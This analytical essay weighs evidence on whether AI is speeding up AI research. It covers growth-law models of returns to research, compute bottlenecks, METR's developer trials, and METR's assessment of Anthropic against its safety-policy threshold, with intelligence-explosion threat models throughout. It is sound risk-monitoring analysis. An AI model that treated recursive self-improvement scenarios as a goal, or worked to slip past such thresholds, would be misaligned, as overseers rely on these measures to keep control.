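No developer had announced a superhuman coder by early December 2026. This doesn't yet refute the April 2025 models, whose median arrival dates were still in the future, but 2026 was the most likely year in Lifland's horizon model.

The time horizon grew at least as fast as predicted. With the median inputs and without AI speeding up AI research, the 80% horizon in May 2026 would be about 1 hour 50 minutes under exponential growth and about 2 hours 20 minutes under superexponential growth. METR's best published result that spring was 3 hours 6 minutes. Part of the difference may come from METR's revised task set, which raised the scores of some newer models.

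Checks over shorter periods had been much less informative. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 26 minutes. The AI 2027 authors calculated that this implied a doubling time of 7 months counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 4 months counting from the publication of their forecast five weeks later.

The group also compares the wider story with events. In the spring it judged that the world was moving at about 65% of the story's pace, and in the later update at 70 to 90%, depending on the measures used. The story's account of coding automation in early 2026 matched events well, as did its estimate that Chinese models would be about six months behind. But China had not merged its AI projects, and AI companies were less secure than the story described. The largest error was in the forecast of public concern about AI, at least as measured by the survey the group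 had chosen. The group also lowered its estimate of how much AI had been speeding up research when the story began.

A long time horizon has turned out to be weaker evidence of superhuman coding than a single threshold suggests. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. An AI could therefore pass Lifland's ten-year mark on these tasks without being able to replace the engineers in his forecast. In METR's November tests, models did badly at work requiring judgment, which points to the same gap the 2025 forecasters had identified when they listed vague instructions and a lack of ready-made tests.

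The shape of the growth curve is still unsettled. In November 2026, METR estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months. The superexponential curve starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months in April 2025 and averages 3.6 months up to November 2026, so a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced the same total growth. Extended another year, the constant rate would give an 80% horizon of about 110 hours in November 2027, and the superexponential curve would give about 690 hours.

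## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Lifland's median in the gaps model moved by four years depending on whether he assumed AI would speed up AI research, and he had to guess the size of the effect. Forecasters had been guessing it since Yudkowsky in 1996. Economists who study innovation model this kind of feedback with an equation whose exponents they can estimate from historical data. By late 2026, researchers had also begun to measure the speed-up directly, with trials of programmers, surveys of research staff, and an eleven-week investigation inside Anthropic.

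### A growth law for research

The usual equation is

(dA/dt)/A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

- A is the efficiency of a technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip. The left-hand side is its growth rate.
- S is the research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- λ is the gain from adding researchers at a given moment. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work.
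- β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β unless research input rises.
- θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research. When λ is 1, r is the number of times A eventually doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

Now suppose the technology does its own research, so that S grows in step with A. Replacing S with A (and letting θ absorb any constant) gives

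(dA/dt)/A = θ·A^(λ−β)

Growth accelerates if λ > β, that is, if r > 1. This is the hyperbolic rule with b = λ − β. Growth is exponential if r = 1 and slows down if r < 1. The table assumes that λ = 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | Months for the next three doublings | Formula reaches infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24, 48, 96 | never |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | never |
| 1.2 | 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 110 months |
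| 2 | 8.5, 6.0, 4.2 | 41 months |
| 5 | 6.9, 4.0, 2.3 | 28 months |

Yudkowsky made a similar distinction in 1998 with his Transcend Point, but he gave no way to locate it. The exponents here can be estimated. When A and S have both grown at steady rates for a long time, the two terms on the right of the original equation must cancel out. So λ times the growth rate of S equals β times the growth rate of A, and r is the growth rate of A divided by that of S.

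### Five doublings of chips for one of research

In 1998 Hanson asked whether anyone had figures on the number of researchers behind Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) supplied them. Transistor counts doubled about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. The paper is also the source of the eighteenfold rise in research effort that Thorstad cites, which is just under 7% a year on the same basis. Dividing 35 by 7 gives an r of 5.

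Chips therefore had returns far above the threshold, even though chip research kept getting harder. As Yudkowsky had argued, they didn't produce an explosion because the researchers were human, and research effort grew at 7% a year regardless of how capable the chips became. The same method gives an r of only about 0.3 for the US economy as a whole.

But an r of 5 doesn't show that chips designed by computers would improve explosively. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so a company that bought a million dollars' worth of test equipment counted as having hired more researchers. This is reasonable when companies expand all their inputs together. We can learn little from it about a case where the thinking multiplies a thousandfold while the test equipment, the factories and the weeks needed to make a trial chip stay the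 same. Applying the figure to a feedback loop means assuming that computing power can replace all of these inputs.

The value of r also depends on how the technology is measured. Halving a transistor's width quadruples the number that fit on a given area. If A were the inverse of a transistor's width instead of the number of transistors, it would have grown half as fast, and r would be 2.5. Both measures are valid descriptions of chips, but in a feedback loop, A must be measured in units that make research input double whenever A doubles. Transistor counts might meet this condition if researchers ran on chips, but an exam score or a chess rating would not.

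### Estimates for AI software

Software efficiency fits that requirement fairly well. If a better algorithm halves the computing needed to run an AI researcher, a company can run twice as many on the computers it already has. A software-only explosion, if one is possible, also wouldn't need new chip factories, so forecasters have tried hardest to estimate r for software.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. That is a growth rate of about 104% a year (59% to 166%). Dividing it by the growth rate of research input gives r, but input growth is harder to measure. If input grew by 50% a year, r is about 2 (1.2 to 3.3), and if it grew by 100%, r is about 1 (0.6 to 1.7). These two input growth rates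 are only illustrations, but the measure of input matters. The computing power that AI companies use for experiments has grown much faster than their research staff, so measuring input by staff gives a higher r than measuring it by computing power.

In *Estimating idea production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) put r at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish, which has an unusually complete public record of its development. That is a little too low for acceleration. Their estimates for other kinds of software were often above 1 but much less certain. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combined evidence of this sort with their own judgement and used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If λ is 1, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last at the bottom of that range and about 40% less time at the top.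 The estimates therefore allow for a rapid slowdown as well as an explosion, and the median is too close to 1 to favour either by much.

### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests need computers. Suppose that research input combines labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas function:

S = L^α·C^(1−α)

If AI multiplies the labour but the supply of computers is fixed, S grows as A^α rather than in proportion to A, and growth accelerates only if α·r is greater than 1. When labour and computing matter equally, α is 0.5 and r has to exceed 2. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 would then be well below that, unless they had already allowed for the computing bottleneck.

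Better algorithms might loosen this limit by reducing the compute each experiment needs. If researchers can learn what they need from small models, doubling efficiency doubles the number of experiments they can run, so C grows along with A. But if they have to test an idea on the largest models, and those models keep growing, the growth uses up the compute saved.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which measures how readily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, adding labour could keep raising research output on a fixed stock of computers, but if it is below 1, output would hit a ceiling. The estimate was 2.58 when they counted experiments by total computing power. When they measured computing power relative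 to the size of the leading models, it was about −0.1, effectively zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more computers. Data on four companies over a decade cannot show which measure is right, and whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on it.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) calls for trials, such as giving research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. Company records are a poor substitute because companies tend to hire researchers and buy computers at the same time, often for the same reason, so nobody can separate the effects afterwards. An experiment could hold one input constant. But a trial with today's researchers would mostly test small changes, such as halving a team's computers, while an intelligence explosion would involve a hundred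 or a thousand times more labour per computer than anyone has ever had.

### Timing programmers

A simpler question is how much AI helps the people who already use it. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. They listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. When AI was allowed, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

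The trial is weak evidence about newer models or people working on unfamiliar code. Its lasting result is the gap between developers' perceived and measured speed, which matters because many claims about AI's effect on research come from asking researchers.

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had returned from the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect, but METR concluded that newer tools probably did speed developers up, and that the trial could no longer reliably measure by how much.

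The design had failed because developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI would finish two of a developer's ten tasks ten times faster, and she keeps those two out of the trial in case she has to do them by hand, the trial measures AI's effect only on the other eight. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made working without AI even less attractive. It regards its estimates as probably a lower bound.

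Surveys depend on how well people judge AI's effect on their work. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence about risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's own trial had shown that people judge AI's effect on their work badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the report that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

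Speed on tasks also differs from the value of the work. A developer using AI may take on tasks that weren't worth doing by hand, such as polishing a chart for an internal meeting. Even if she does them ten times faster, her employer gains little. And if coding takes up half of a researcher's time on each project, making it instant can at most double the number of projects completed.

Part of that other half goes into choosing what to try next. Skill at this eases the hardware bottleneck, because a researcher who wastes fewer experiments gets more out of a fixed stock of computers. It is unclear how far such skill can replace hardware. The most valuable decisions at an AI company concern training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Judgement about those runs might improve more slowly than coding, or might limit progress once everything else is fast.

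### What "about twice as fast" refers to

These are all measurements of inputs. In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to measure the result, which is how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how the study was run. METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with combined hours equal to roughly two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and headcount. They took no payment and did not test Anthropic's unreleased models themselves.

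METR published the findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Most of the team thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A speedup near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the baseline period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on METR's graph, *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 in the baseline period. "Twice as fast" therefore compares two slopes, and doesn't mean that the models are twice as good or that researchers get twice as much done. If each point on the index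 represents a fixed percentage gain in efficiency, a company whose efficiency used to triple each year would now see it increase ninefold.

Comparing slopes requires an interval scale, and the index is only assumed to be one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR tried other assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. The resulting estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed.

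The ratio also depends on which models are included. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

### A jump, a steeper slope, or a late arrival

A ratio of slopes can mislead if progress came in one leap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, a new and larger family of models, and an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the unreleased models that METR added to the graph rule this out. Adding them also raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay redrew the graph several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits well, which would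 still be a large acceleration but well short of a doubling.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, responded to METR's report with a different explanation. The industry's best scores had already begun to rise about twice as fast in 2024, a change that Epoch AI connects with reasoning models. According to nostalgebraist, that acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed no sign of it until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If AI assistance had then doubled the pace again, the best scores should now be rising four times as fast as they did before 2024, but they are not. Each company may have sped up only once, by training models to reason on a large scale, with Anthropic doing so later than OpenAI.

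This would also explain why the ratio is lower for all developers together, since their baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, already includes much of OpenAI's faster period. The argument depends on sparse data, as nostalgebraist says, and it can't account for evidence that only METR has seen. But it attributes OpenAI's acceleration to a specific cause unrelated to coding agents, which were too weak in 2024 to have driven it.

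### How METR inferred the cause

METR had no version of Anthropic without AI to use as a control, so it worked largely by ruling out other causes. It was confident that training compute had not started to grow faster. It thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR calls that figure a guess with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number.

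In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence, which seems right since its own volunteers had misjudged a 19% slowdown.

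Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks 12 may be about right. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she infers the increase in labour from the increase in progress. If total progress has doubled in speed while computing power grows as before, progress in algorithms must have sped up by more than that, perhaps 2 to 3 times. If labour and experiments contribute equally to algorithms (a Cobb-Douglas formula with α = 0.5), labour must have risen by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining it takes more help over time. Allowing for this, she arrives at about 10.

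The match with the staff poll is less impressive than it looks, because it depends on the value chosen for α. An algorithmic speed-up of 2.5 would require 3.7 times as much labour if α were 0.7, and 21 times as much if α were 0.3. The calculation also assumes that AI caused the acceleration. It shows that a doubling would require an enormous amount of help from AI, so a reader who doubts that researchers have become ten times as productive could equally take it as a reason to doubt METR's estimate of the cause.

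Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on r, and can't be inferred from a single rise from one slope to another. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three stages: better AI does more research labour, more labour produces more research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks the report is strong evidence on the first stage, because the labour seems to have grown a great deal for only two years' worth of ordinary progress. It is weaker evidence that labour can make up for scarce computing. A doubling without faster growth in computing counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but is compatible with a limit at several times today's pace.

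Davidson also points out that sceptics can't dismiss the acceleration entirely. If AI did not supply the extra labour, and neither hiring nor computing for experiments sped up, ordinary research must have become more productive. Those higher returns to research would themselves make an explosion more likely. On nostalgebraist's account, however, the higher returns came from one new training method and might not last.

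### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the version in force since July 2026 counts progress as doubled when one year brings what would take two years at the baseline pace. The baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, checked against its fastest sustained period of progress without such help. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects a doubling, AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

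This differs from METR's comparison, which uses Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline. If that period was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, the index could rise 1.9 times as fast as it did then and still fall well short of twice the company's best earlier pace.

Anthropic's public risk report in August described the acceleration as "by less than a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, though most of the researchers involved leaned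 towards thinking they had not. Nobody can measure progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2, so applying a policy that depends on the difference requires judgement.

On 2 November, Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although this was uncertain. In a second amendment the next day, Anthropic announced that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

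It makes sense for a safety policy to count expected acceleration. Benchmark scores reflect research done months earlier, and Anthropic admits in the amended filing that it had previously recognised an acceleration only after it had happened. A company that waited for proof would take precautions late. But the announcement adds little to METR's report as evidence for the feedback hypothesis. It is a forecast by the company that sells the models, and Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

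### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can check the claim that Anthropic's released models have improved faster since late 2025. Anyone with enough money can run the models on benchmarks, and nostalgebraist finds the faster improvement in Epoch's ordinary index, without using Anthropic's version. Outsiders can also refit METR's graph, as dprkay did, but they have to trust Anthropic for the scores of unreleased models and METR for the statement about training compute.

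Readers can't check why the acceleration happened. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redacted material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of particular bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said these details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible because a list of what limits progress at the leading company would be useful to its rivals. METR was free to say where the missing evidence mattered, but it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

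That judgement is somewhat more credible because it went against the expectations of several people close to the subject. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has studied the question for years, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026.

The scores of released models will provide a further test. If Anthropic's acceleration was a delayed effect of reasoning training, its index should continue along a straight line at the new slope, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI is doing a growing share of the research and returns are high enough, the line should keep getting steeper through 2027 even if computing power grows no faster. The test will work only if benchmarks are hard enough to measure the new models, and Anthropic's benchmarks are already close to saturated.
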